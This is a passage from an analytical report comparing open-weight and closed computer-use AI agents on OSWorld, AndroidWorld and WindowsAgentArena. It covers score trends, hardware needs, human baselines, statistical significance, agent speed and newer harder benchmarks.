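There are two reasons for caution about the 84.3%. First, Qwen states neither the step limit nor the harness. The same table gives Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Plus 73.3%, which matches its official score using screenshots and 100 steps. The settings for Qwen3.8-27B were probably similar, but the official table had no entry for it as of 7 August, a week before its release. Second, Alibaba has not disclosed the training data, and OSWorld's tasks and grading scripts have been public since 2024, so the model may have been trained on them. An outside team could check for both problems by rerunning the model on the original tasks and on reworded versions.

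Qwen3.8-Max itself does not belong in the open-weight record. Alibaba (2026) announced it as a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that accepts images, and released weights on 12 August. But Qwen describes the downloadable version as text-only, while the hosted version adds image input. Any score the hosted version gets from screenshots is therefore a closed-model score. The downloadable version could still attempt OSWorld from the accessibility tree or with code, as GPT-5.4 did, but that score would not be comparable with the screenshot scores above.

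Two more releases came in the autumn. H Company's *Holo4* (2026), dated 28 September, introduced models that can click and type, write and run code, and call other software directly, often within one task. H Company published the weights of both versions, Holo4-27B and Holo4-35B-A3B. If Holo4 used all these tools on OSWorld, its score would be comparable with the official entries that allow code, which do not include Holo3's 80.4%.

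On 4 November, Tencent announced Hy4, its first model that can operate a computer. Dotson (2026), in *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model*, reports that it has 770 billion parameters, 49 billion of them active. According to Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026), Tencent had promised the final weights but not published them a day later, so Hy4 was not open-weight at that point.

### What a 27-billion-parameter model needs

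Qwen3.8-27B can run on a good home computer with its weights rounded to lower precision. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 54 GB, more than an ordinary graphics card holds. Rounding them to about 4 bits reduces this to roughly 13.5 GB. Some parts need higher precision and the program needs working memory, so Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B* recommends 17 to 19 GB of graphics and system memory combined. A single 24 GB graphics card is enough. The 84.3% success rate probably comes from the full-precision model, and rounding may lower it somewhat.

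The agent also needs memory for its history. Of the model's 64 layers, only 16 store information about every earlier token. Each of them stores 2,048 numbers per token, so at two bytes per number a token takes

16 × 2,048 × 2 = 65,536 bytes.

The model's full window of 262,144 tokens would therefore require about 17 GB on top of the weights. If a screenshot takes about 2,600 tokens, as it did in Qwen2-VL, an agent that kept every screenshot would nearly fill that window in a 100-step task. Agents seldom keep them all. EvoCUA keeps the five most recent screenshots and a text summary of earlier steps, and five screenshots would need less than 1 GB. Alibaba's example server commands for the model use the full window and divide the work among four graphics processors.

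A mixture-of-experts model of similar size needs about as much memory but much less computation. Holo3-35B-A3B uses 3 billion parameters per token, a ninth as many as Qwen3.8-27B, so it should produce each action considerably faster on the same machine. H Company's *Holo3.1* describes the next version, the first for which the company released compressed weights. The company recommends a recent Mac with 36 GB of memory for the 35-billion-parameter model. Holo3.1 also comes in sizes of 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters.

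Running this kind of agent locally matters because its screenshots may show private email, customer records or anything else that is open. With a closed model, every screenshot goes to the developer's servers.

### The distance to closed models

One measure of the lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model reaching the same score. Release dates are a better guide than the dates in the official table, which show when XLANG Lab tested a model, sometimes weeks after its release. The comparison below excludes frameworks that combine several models.

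| Level | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (62.9%) | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 (63.3%) | about four months |
| 72% | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (72.7%) | Holo3-35B-A3B, March 2026 (77.8%) | under two months |
| 80% | Claude Opus 4.7, by May 2026 (82.8%) | Holo3-35B-A3B, March 2026 (80.4%) | none |

*OSWorld-Verified scores, with release dates. The 72.7% is the figure in Alibaba's comparison, and the 82.8% is Anthropic's rerun of Opus 4.7 with an improved harness. Holo3's two scores are H Company's own and the official average.*

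In official runs alone, the lag at the middle level is similar, at six weeks. The first closed model above 72% in the official table is Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 72.1% on 8 March, and the first open models are Kimi K2.6 and Holo3, both on 20 April.

The result at 80% is less certain. Holo3 is the first single model above 80% in the official table, almost three months before Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. But its average is so close to 80% that a third run could have pulled it below, and Opus 4.7 passed 80% only after Anthropic fixed its harness. The safest conclusion is that open and closed models reached 80% at about the same time.

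Holo3 is also a specialized model, while the closed models in the table are general-purpose. Among general-purpose open models, Qwen3.8-27B passed 80% in August, at least twelve weeks after Opus 4.7 became available. Moonshot released Kimi K3 shortly before Qwen3.8, so the lag would be a few weeks shorter if Kimi K3 also scores above 80%. All three rows are consistent with a lag of two to four months for general-purpose open models and sometimes no lag for specialized ones.

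By the end of the summer, the top scores were close. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 led the single models with 86.0% in an official run on 1 August, 1.7 points above the figure Alibaba reported for Qwen3.8-27B two weeks later. The standard error of that difference is about 2.6 points, so the gap is too small to establish which model is better at these tasks.

The scores of open and closed models are close partly because of the benchmark. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, and a model that already completes most of the valid ones can't raise its score much further. A stronger closed model can therefore score nearly the same as a weaker open one.

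Qwen3.8-27B was further behind on broader tests. The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines nine evaluations of economically useful work. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on it, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, while Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 and Kimi K3 scored 60. Only three closed models ranked above Qwen3.8-Max, so the best open models were also close to the closed ones on this index, but they have far more than 27 billion parameters. Qwen3.8-27B also trailed in Alibaba's own results, scoring 33.4 on JobBench, a set of professional tasks, compared with 57.4 for Fable 5.

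## Android and Windows: the same models on the other two benchmarks

By September 2026, the best open-weight model completed 85.1% of AndroidWorld's phone tasks, about the same as the best open-weight score on OSWorld. The best open-weight score on WindowsAgentArena was 66.2%. At the end of 2025, open models had completed about 70% of the phone tasks but fewer than half of the tasks on either desktop benchmark.

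### AndroidWorld: from 46.6% to 85.1%

In 2024, Rawles and colleagues got 30.6% on AndroidWorld with the closed GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance's UI-TARS-72B-DPO, one of the first open-weight models with a published score on the benchmark, reached 46.6% in January 2025. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the paper on GUI-Owl-1.5, lists this score and those of ByteDance's next two models. The scores for Holo2 and Holo4 are H Company's own, as copied on the *AndroidWorld* page of LLM Reference, a site that tracks model results.

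| Model | Date | Success rate | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | January 2025 | 46.6% | published |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | April 2025 | 64.2% | private |
| UI-TARS-2 | September 2025 | 73.3% | no release announced |
| Holo2-30B-A3B | November 2025 | 71.6% | published, non-commercial licence |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Thinking | February 2026 | 71.6% | published |
| Holo3.1-35B-A3B | June 2026 | 79.3% | published |
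| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 81.9% | published |
| Holo4-27B | September 2026 | 85.1% | published |

*AndroidWorld, 116 tasks, each with its own step limit. The developers measured the scores themselves.*

The scores for UI-TARS-1.5 and UI-TARS-2 don't count as open-weight results, and Xu and colleagues list no AndroidWorld score for the downloadable UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Holo2-30B-A3B's score counts because H Company released the weights, although companies need H Company's permission to use them commercially.

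Scores kept rising in 2026. H Company built Holo3 mainly for browsers and desktops, and it completed 67% of the phone tasks. Holo3.1 extended the model to phones and reached 79.3%. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions rose from 58% to 72%. Qwen reports a similar gain between two models of the same size, from 70.3% for Qwen3.6-27B to 81.9% for Qwen3.8-27B. Each of these increases is about two standard errors.

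Holo4-27B's 85.1% is an average of two to four runs in H Company's own harness. Its 3.2-point lead over Qwen3.8-27B is smaller than the standard error of the difference (about 4.9 points), so either model could be better on phones. The faster Holo4-35B-A3B scored 77.6%, slightly below Holo3.1.

Open-weight models score at least as high as closed ones on this benchmark. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) lists 80.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1, 70.7% for GPT-5.4-Pro and 56.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The paper's own agent scored 82.6% in July, but it counts as an open-weight result only if its developers have released the checkpoint.

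Outside teams have matched some of the developers' scores and fallen short of others. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reported an average of 69.3% for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B over three seeds, close to the published 69.8%. *AndroidFlux* (2026) reported 75.9% for the same model in one set-up and 66.4% in a Docker container, a difference of 11 tasks. For the older GUI-Owl-7B, both *AndroidFlux* results were five to six points below the published 66.4%.

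Qwen3-VL also scored lower when outside researchers tested it. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) reports 40.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 50.9% for the 32-billion one, while Xu and colleagues list 47.6% and 57.3% for the versions that do not reason before acting. The lower scores come from runs with M3A, the basic agent program supplied with AndroidWorld, so the harness may explain the difference.

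The largest discrepancy is for FinalRun, a composite system. Its developer reports 97.4%, but *AndroidFlux* measured 71.6%. *AndroidFlux* tested a version made up of M3A plus knowledge of the apps, so it may have lacked parts of the original. Scores above 90% from such systems are therefore weak evidence until someone else reproduces them.

### Why phones were easier at first

Xu and colleagues tested or collected scores for the same models on all three benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare the platforms directly.

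| Model | AndroidWorld | OSWorld-Verified | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.0% | 33.9% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 57.3% | 32.6% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 63.7% | 41.0% | 42.9% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B-Instruct | 67.9% | 43.5% | 25.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Thinking | 71.6% | 52.9% | 35.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct | 69.8% | 56.5% | 44.8% |

*From Xu and colleagues, February 2026. Their table gives no step limits. "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before acting, and "Instruct" models do not.*

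Every model in the table scores highest on AndroidWorld, by at least 13 points. But people complete 80.0% of AndroidWorld tasks and between 72% and 75% of tasks on the two desktop benchmarks, so the phone tasks are at most slightly easier for them.

A phone shows fewer and larger buttons than a desktop, so a model that clicks inaccurately should lose less. This probably helped, but it can't be the main reason for the higher scores on AndroidWorld than on OSWorld. Button size hardly matters to an agent that works from the accessibility tree, yet with the tree, GPT-4 Turbo completed 30.6% of AndroidWorld in 2024 and GPT-4 only 12.24% of OSWorld. The two tests had different harnesses and step limits, but an 18-point gap is hard to attribute to those alone. EvoCUA's gain on OSWorld supports the same conclusion, since it came without any improvement in clicking.

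Agents need a smaller set of actions on a phone than on a desktop. On a phone they mostly tap, swipe, type and go back, while a desktop adds right-clicks, dragging, double-clicks and key combinations. AndroidWorld also lets an agent open any app by name instead of searching for its icon. When Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scored 69.7%, Google had supplied extra functions for opening apps, long presses and returning to the home screen. However, WindowsAgentArena also has a function for opening programs, and open models scored lowest there. The size of the effect is unknown without a test that runs one model on the same phone tasks with and without the shortcuts.

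AndroidWorld covers 20 apps, compared with 11 programs in WindowsAgentArena and eight in OSWorld. But a typical phone app does much less than a desktop program. An expense tracker has a handful of screens, while LibreOffice Calc has long menus, formulas and charts.

The effect of model size supports this explanation. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B has 16 times as many parameters as the 2-billion-parameter version, yet it scores only 1.9 points higher on AndroidWorld, compared with 13 points higher on OSWorld-Verified and 19 on WindowsAgentArena. Larger models usually know more about individual programs, and that knowledge seems to matter less on phones. The *AndroidFlux* reruns are less clear. In Docker, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% and the 32-billion one 66.4%, but in the other set-up the larger model led by 9.5 points.

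Developers can generate practice tasks in bulk from AndroidWorld's templates, but for OSWorld they needed systems like EvoCUA's to do this. Xu and colleagues generated tasks for every platform. Their annotators mapped the subtasks in each application, and each path through the map became a task with blanks for names and other details.

Training did not consistently raise phone scores more than desktop scores, as it should have if easy practice explained the phone lead. From Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Thinking, the AndroidWorld score rose by 21.6 points and the OSWorld score by 19.0. Between the 32-billion-parameter Instruct models, the gains were 12.5 and 23.9 points, respectively. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct already scored 25 points higher on AndroidWorld than on OSWorld before this training, although Alibaba may have included phone data in its original training.

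A model's earlier training can reverse the order. Holo3 scored 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified but 67% on AndroidWorld. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% and 56.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% and 62.0%. These models probably did worse on phones because their developers had concentrated on desktops and browsers. H Company's 12-point gain with Holo3.1 shows that phone training can close such a gap quickly.

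The early lead on phones therefore probably came from simpler apps and from developers training their models for phones. The lead remains for at least one training method, described in *PACT* (2026) and adapted separately to each platform. In November 2026, the phone version completed 80 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, or 69.0%. The desktop version completed 163 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, or 44.2%, with a 100-step limit and no partial credit.

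### WindowsAgentArena: from 10.4% to 66.2%

When Bonatti and colleagues launched WindowsAgentArena in 2024, their agent Navi completed 19.5% of the tasks with a closed OpenAI model. Early open models did worse. Wizwand's *Computer Use on Windows Agent Arena (test)*, a results tracker, lists 10.4% for the small Kimi-VL-A3B in May 2025. UI-TARS-1.5 is first on the same list with 42.1%, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 38.9%.

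Sources disagree about which version of UI-TARS-1.5 scored that 42.1%. Wizwand's *Operating System Agent Control on WindowsAgentArena* lists it for the downloadable 7-billion-parameter version, but Xu and colleagues list it for the full model and report 15.9% for the 7-billion one. Xu and colleagues are probably right, because the full model also beat the smaller one by about 15 points on OSWorld, and a separate test of the smaller model would be unlikely to produce exactly the same 42.1%. If so, the open-weight figure is 15.9%, not the 42.1% that some tables show.

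Qwen3-VL made the first large jump in late 2025. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 42.9% with written reasoning and 30.9% without it, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors. Reasoning does not always help on Windows. It lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 28.8% to 24.1% and barely changed that of GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, which scored 44.1% with reasoning and 44.8% without. ByteDance's closed UI-TARS-2 still led them all with 50.6%.

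The highest open-weight result is the 66.2% that *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) reported for UI-Mate-27B in August 2026. The paper compares this result with those of a range of open and closed models.

| Model | Weights | OSWorld-Verified | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | open | 52.5% | 47.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | open | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| ScaleCUA-Qwen3.5-9B | open | 68.7% | 38.1% |
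| UI-Mate-9B | open | 66.2% | 61.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 73.1% | 63.3% |
| UI-Mate-27B | open | 77.0% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | closed | 81.2% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 83.4% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 78.7% | 70.4% |

*From UI-Mate, August 2026. The paper gives no step limit for either benchmark.*

Tencent's *UI Mate 9B* model card lists an Apache 2.0 licence and also includes the 27-billion-parameter checkpoint. UI-Mate-27B trails GPT-5.5 by 4.2 points and leads Kimi K2.6 by 2.9. With only 154 tasks, the standard error of these differences is more than 5 points, so the ranking of the three models could easily change in another run.

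On Windows, UI-Mate-27B scored 19.1 points higher than Qwen3.6-27B, the model Tencent trained it from. This difference may somewhat overstate the gain. Tencent measured Qwen3.6-27B at 52.5% on OSWorld-Verified, while Alibaba reports 63.9%. If Tencent's harness suits the model poorly, it could have lowered the model's Windows score too.

OSWorld scores are an unreliable guide to Windows scores. UI-Mate-9B and ScaleCUA-Qwen3.5-9B both started from Qwen3.5-9B, and ScaleCUA did slightly better on OSWorld-Verified. On Windows, UI-Mate-9B led by 23.6 points, more than four standard errors. Qwen3.5-9B had scored 37.5% there before either team trained it, so ScaleCUA's training brought almost no benefit on Windows. Skills learned on Linux can still carry over to Windows. Meituan trained EvoCUA on Ubuntu, and its Windows score was 13.6 points higher than the one Xu and colleagues list for its backbone,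 nearly as large a gain as on OSWorld.

All nine models, including the closed ones, score lower on Windows than on OSWorld. Most of the Windows tasks came from OSWorld, so unfamiliar software can't fully explain the gap. Bonatti and colleagues adapted those tasks before XLANG Lab repaired the originals, so some of the faults may remain in the Windows versions and lower every model's score.

The harness has as much influence on Windows as it does on Linux. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct on Windows tasks with a 50-step limit and changed only the harness. The model scored 31.7% with Qwen's own harness, 38.2% with Agent S3 and 44.7% with a harness that the team had developed automatically on OSWorld. The team finalized that harness before running any Windows tasks, and changed only the parts that connect it to the operating system. Its 13.0-point gain over Qwen's harness is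 about as large as the 13.9-point gap between Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and the trained GUI-Owl-1.5-32B.

In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang and colleagues report an even higher score for a closed model. On 111 of the 154 tasks, with partial credit counted, GPT-5.4 scored 80.9% with their HCU interface and 71.9% with CUA Driver. It fully completed 88 tasks with HCU, or 79.3%. If the 43 missing tasks were harder than average, the score on the full benchmark would be lower, so this result doesn't establish a lead over the scores in the table.

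### Why few developers report Windows scores

The comparison table in Xu and colleagues' paper shows how few models had Windows scores in early 2026. It covers 28 models or model versions besides their own. Of these, 22 have an OSWorld-Verified score, 19 have an AndroidWorld score and only 10, all from Alibaba or ByteDance, have a WindowsAgentArena score.

Few results have been added since. Qwen's table for Qwen3.8-27B includes OSWorld-Verified and AndroidWorld but not WindowsAgentArena. Windows appears there only as one of five platforms in RecreationBench, an in-house test of rebuilding applications, with a single combined score. The conclusion of the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) covers OSWorld and several newer phone tests but doesn't mention AndroidWorld or WindowsAgentArena.

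The work of setting up WindowsAgentArena is probably one reason. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes the benchmark as running real Windows 11 virtual machines inside Docker containers, with a fast mode that uses Microsoft's Azure cloud. A team that already runs thousands of Ubuntu machines would have to build and maintain a second system for a benchmark that overlaps heavily with OSWorld.

Training on Windows is harder to justify for the same reason, since projects such as DART and EvoCUA built their training systems around Ubuntu. Tencent did train on Windows, using an internal cloud system that runs Ubuntu, Windows and macOS through one interface. This may partly explain why UI-Mate did so well on Windows, although the paper doesn't separate the effect of Windows practice from the rest of the training.

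Licensing may add to the difficulty, because Windows is a commercial product with licence terms, while anyone can copy an Ubuntu machine freely. This is an inference from how the two systems are sold, and developers may have had other reasons for leaving Windows out.

### The best open-weight scores by half-year

| Period | OSWorld | AndroidWorld | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 3.0% (Mixtral-8x7B) | – | not yet launched |
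| Jul–Dec 2024 | 10.3% (Aguvis-72B) | – | – |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 27.4% (UI-TARS-1.5-7B) | 46.6% (UI-TARS-72B-DPO) | 15.9% (UI-TARS-1.5-7B) |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 45.0% (OpenCUA-72B) | 71.6% (Holo2-30B-A3B) | 42.9% (Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking) |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 80.4% (Holo3-35B-A3B) | 79.3% (Holo3.1-35B-A3B) | 63.3% (Kimi K2.6) |
| Jul–Dec 2026 | 84.3% (Qwen3.8-27B) | 85.1% (Holo4-27B) | 66.2% (UI-Mate-27B) |

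*Single models with confirmed public weights, placed by release date. Some tests came later: Kimi K2.6's Windows score dates from August 2026. The 2024 OSWorld scores are from the original version, with 15 steps for Mixtral and probably for Aguvis. The later ones are from OSWorld-Verified, with 100 steps except for Qwen3.8-27B, whose limit Qwen does not state. A dash means that no score meets these conditions.*

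AndroidWorld scores were 19 points higher than OSWorld scores in early 2025 and 27 points higher in late 2025, but the gap disappeared within six months. Alibaba's two 27-billion-parameter models show the same change. Qwen3.6-27B scored 6.4 points higher on AndroidWorld than on OSWorld-Verified, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 2.4 points lower on AndroidWorld than on OSWorld-Verified.

The Windows column probably understates what open models can do. Qwen3.8-27B beats UI-Mate-27B by 7.3 points on OSWorld-Verified, but Qwen has published no WindowsAgentArena score for it. Its weights are public, so any team with the Windows set-up could run the test.

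## What the human baselines measured

The human success rates come from three small studies of people with ordinary computer skills, who had one scored attempt at each task. None of the three teams mentions a time limit.

| | OSWorld | AndroidWorld | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 72.36% | 80.0% | 74.5% |
| People | computer science students, number not given | two software engineers | one casual Windows user |
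| Knowledge of the software | none beforehand | some screens unfamiliar | not stated |
| Outside help | not stated | not stated | none, and no internet |
| Time | median of 112 seconds per task | roughly one minute per task | about 1.5 hours in total |

*From the original papers. The AndroidWorld time is an estimate: agents needed 2.5 to 3.9 minutes per task, about three times as long as people.*

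Xie and colleagues do not say how many students took part in the OSWorld study, but their figures indicate how many results they recorded. The human success rate for each application corresponds to a whole number of completed tasks, and these add up to 267 of the 369 tasks. Each task therefore almost certainly has one result, from one student.

For AndroidWorld, Rawles and colleagues gave each of two engineers one attempt per task. The reported 80.0% success rate is probably an average over both engineers, because 80.0% of 116 tasks is 92.8, a score one engineer could not get in a single pass even with half credits. Six other volunteers had already worked through the tasks and found more than 30 bugs, which the team fixed.

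The WindowsAgentArena participant had to decide whether each task was possible before attempting it. After a failure, Bonatti and colleagues demonstrated a correct method and asked the participant to repeat the task so they could count the steps. The participant averaged about 35 seconds per task, including these repeats. That left little time to search through menus, so a more patient user might have scored higher.

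### Why people failed a quarter of the tasks

The OSWorld students completed 84.91% of the tasks that took them less than a minute and 81.08% of those that took one to three minutes, but only 49.57% of those that took longer. The last group contains about 30% of the tasks and 58 of the 102 failures. These times partly reflect the students' own difficulties, since someone who can't find a setting will take longer and is more likely to fail.

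The Windows results suggest that knowing the program matters more than the number of actions. The participant's success correlated at −0.77 with their difficulty ratings, but only −0.11 with the number of steps. They completed 83.3% of spreadsheet tasks, which took 15.3 steps on average, but only 42.8% of tasks in the VLC media player, which took 6.6. The VLC tasks included removing the cone icon from the opening screen and changing the colour of the volume slider, which even a regular user may never have tried. However, the participant rated each task after learning whether they had failed it, which probably strengthened the correlation between rated difficulty and success.

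On AndroidWorld, most human errors came from misreading the instructions or from small slips, such as typing the wrong file extension. Unfamiliar screens caused the rest. The OSWorld students also made careless mistakes, especially in repetitive work such as copying, pasting and editing many spreadsheet cells. They completed 61.7% of the spreadsheet tasks and 80.9% of the presentation tasks.

A grading script fails a task over a small slip such as a wrong file extension, which a colleague could fix in seconds by renaming the file. The faulty scripts and ambiguous instructions in the original OSWorld may also account for some of the 102 failures. In the 30 impossible tasks, newcomers cannot easily tell a missing feature from one they haven't found.

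People can pass all the tasks if they know what to do. For *OSWorld-Human*, two computer science graduate students worked out a solution to each of the 369 tasks, using the forum answers and guides the tasks were based on and, where needed, OSWorld's reference files. They performed every solution in the virtual machine and passed every check. This isn't a fair baseline, because the students worked from the answers. A practised user without the answers would probably score somewhere between 72% and 100%, but none of these studies shows where.

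### Testing the lead over the human rate

Human rates have sampling error, just as model scores do. The standard error of the difference between a model's rate p₁ and the human rate p₂ on n tasks combines the two:

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

| Benchmark | Open-weight model | Score | Human rate | Difference in points | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | 72.4% | +8.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
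| OSWorld-Verified | Qwen3.8-27B | 84.3% | 72.4% | +11.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| AndroidWorld | Qwen3.8-27B | 81.9% | 80.0% | +1.9 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| AndroidWorld | Holo4-27B | 85.1% | 80.0% | +5.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| WindowsAgentArena | UI-Mate-27B | 66.2% | 74.5% | −8.3 | 5.2 | −1.6 |

*Model scores from April to September 2026. Holo3 had 100 steps, and AndroidWorld sets its own limit for each task. The developers of Qwen3.8-27B and UI-Mate-27B state no step limit for the desktop scores. The human rate in the OSWorld rows comes from the original 2024 tasks.*

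A ratio above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, so both models have a clear lead on OSWorld, and Qwen3.8-27B's is well outside the sampling error. Holo3's ratio would be almost 4 if the human rate were exact, but it is lower because the students' results also vary by chance.

On AndroidWorld, Qwen3.8-27B leads the two engineers by about two tasks, which is too few to show that it performs better than they do. Holo4-27B's larger lead is also within the margin of error. A model would have to complete 104 of the 116 tasks, or 89.7%, for its lead to be significant at the 5% level. On WindowsAgentArena, the best open-weight score is below the human rate, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

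These calculations account only for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. If success rates differ between people with a standard deviation of τ, and m people attempt every task, the choice of people adds about τ²/m to the variance of the human success rate. WindowsAgentArena had one participant, so if τ were 5 points, the standard error of its human success rate would rise from 3.5 points to 6.1.

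A single participant isn't enough to calculate τ, but the Windows and OSWorld studies share many tasks, so comparing them gives some indication of it. The OSWorld students completed 61.7% of their spreadsheet tasks and 70.6% of their VLC tasks, while the Windows participant completed 83.3% and 42.8%. These gaps of more than 20 points in opposite directions suggest that a different participant could have produced a noticeably different baseline, although the task sets overlap only in part and each gap is only about two standard errors.

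### An old baseline for a repaired test

The students attempted the OSWorld tasks before the July 2025 repairs. Xie and colleagues still list 72.36% as the human baseline on OSWorld's official page, and they give no new measurement for the repaired version. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) compared the leading agents with the same figure in July, and *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) did so in September.

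If the repairs had turned 24 of the students' 102 failures into successes, the human rate would be 78.9%, and Qwen3.8-27B's lead would shrink to 5.4 points, or 1.9 standard errors, just short of statistical significance. An increase that large is possible, but many of the repairs fixed tasks that had gone out of date since 2024, and those repairs would not have changed the students' results. A new study of people on OSWorld-Verified would settle the question.

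The students behind the 72.36% baseline had never used the programs, while many of the models had trained on similar software. The closest human equivalent to a trained agent is someone who has practised with LibreOffice and GIMP. Even a clear lead over the baseline would therefore show only that a model completes more of these short tasks than a capable beginner does on a first try, not that it is better than an experienced office worker.

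The total score also doesn't show which tasks people and agents fail. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that people did better at visual editing, such as removing all the highlighting from a document, while agents did better where a command was enough, such as recording processor use for 30 seconds. People were also about as successful on tasks that used several applications (73.27%) as they were overall, whereas the early agents usually did much worse on these tasks than overall. A model can therefore have a higher total than people and still fail at tasks that most people find easy.

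### Steps and time

A success rate gives an agent the same credit for finishing in one minute as in forty. The team behind *OSWorld-Human* measured the difference by counting the fewest actions a person would need for each task, from 2.8 on average in GIMP to 13.2 in the spreadsheet program. They then calculated an efficiency score for 16 agents:

(1/n) Σ rᵢ(hᵢ/aᵢ) × (1 − f/S).

Here rᵢ is 1 if the agent completes task i and 0 if it fails, hᵢ is the human step count, and aᵢ is the agent's. An agent that takes twice as many steps as necessary thus earns half credit for a success. The final factor penalizes agents that waste steps on failures, where f is the average length of a failed attempt and S is the step limit.

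On the original OSWorld, the open-weight UI-TARS-72B-DPO had a success rate of 23.7% and an efficiency score of 11.0% with a limit of 50 steps. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had a success rate of 26.5% and an efficiency score of 6.6% with a limit of 100. The newer model completed slightly more tasks but used its steps much less efficiently.

The main result of *OSWorld-Human* is that even the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. The lower figure is Agent S2's success rate with Gemini 2.5 divided by its efficiency score. The higher figure comes from a stricter count, which groups actions into one step if a person could perform them all from the same screenshot. Both figures include a penalty for failed attempts, so they probably overstate the extra steps in successful ones. For example, if failed attempts used half the step limit on average, the agent's successful attempts would have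 taken only about a third more steps than the minimum.

*ComponentBench* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using 278 short tasks that each test one type of interface control. All three human annotators completed every task, and their action counts differed by about 5%. On the tasks they solved, agents took 1.27 to 3.02 times as many actions as people.

The difference in time was much larger in 2025. In the *OSWorld-Human* tests, an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which the paper estimates a beginner could do in under 30 seconds. Agent S2 needed more than 40 minutes to create a user account with access to a single folder. The agents spent most of the time on calls to the large models that planned each step and reviewed the results. These calls slowed as the task went on because the agent sent its whole history each time.

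By September 2026, the fastest strong agents had caught up with the students in speed. Aggarwal and colleagues timed agents on 50 representative OSWorld tasks, excluding setup and grading time. Two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 86 and 90 seconds per task at low reasoning settings. The students' median was 112 seconds, and their average must have been higher, since a considerable number of tasks took them 15 minutes or more.

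More reasoning can save time. At its low setting, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 492 seconds and 56 steps per task, often because it kept repeating actions that didn't work. At the medium setting, it wrote more text but averaged only 268 seconds and 32.5 steps.

Open-weight models were still slower than closed ones. Kimi K3 at its maximum reasoning setting matched the score of GPT-6 Astra at its high setting but took 4.4 times as long. Astra averaged 90 to 127 seconds per task from its low to its extra-high setting, so Kimi K3 probably needed about seven to nine minutes. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested the open-weight MiniMax M3 and GLM-5V Turbo. For each of the three open models, at least one closed agent had a better combination of score and speed, and at least one had a better combination of score and cost.

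## How the same models do on newer tests

Open-weight models that score about as well as closed ones on OSWorld-Verified do much worse on four tests published between May and November 2026. Alibaba reports that Qwen3.8-27B completes 84.3% of OSWorld-Verified, but outside researchers recorded 32.1% on OSWorld-Pro and 1.2% on OS-Omni. The best closed models' scores fall less, except on OSWorld 2.0, where the typical task takes a person more than an hour and no model completes half of the tasks.

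### What the four tests ask and how they score

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) appeared in May with 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office programs, creative software and programming tools. AI agents wrote the tasks, the starting files and the grading scripts. A script makes about seven checks per task, and all of them must pass for the task to count as a success. The scripts read each application's stored data, so they catch errors that are nearly invisible in a screenshot, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two. On 120 attempts that people also graded, the scripts' results matched the human grades 113 times. Wei and colleagues did not measure how many of the tasks people can complete.

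*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) instead scores attempts by subgoal. Its 305 tasks have an average of 9.2 subgoals each, which the agent must complete in order. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, reviews the whole attempt and judges which subgoals the agent achieved. The success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal. The model's verdicts matched the human verdicts on 94.1% of subgoals, and a second person's matched on 95.6%. People spent more than 5,000 hours labelling recorded attempts but did not attempt the tasks themselves, so this test has no human success rate either.

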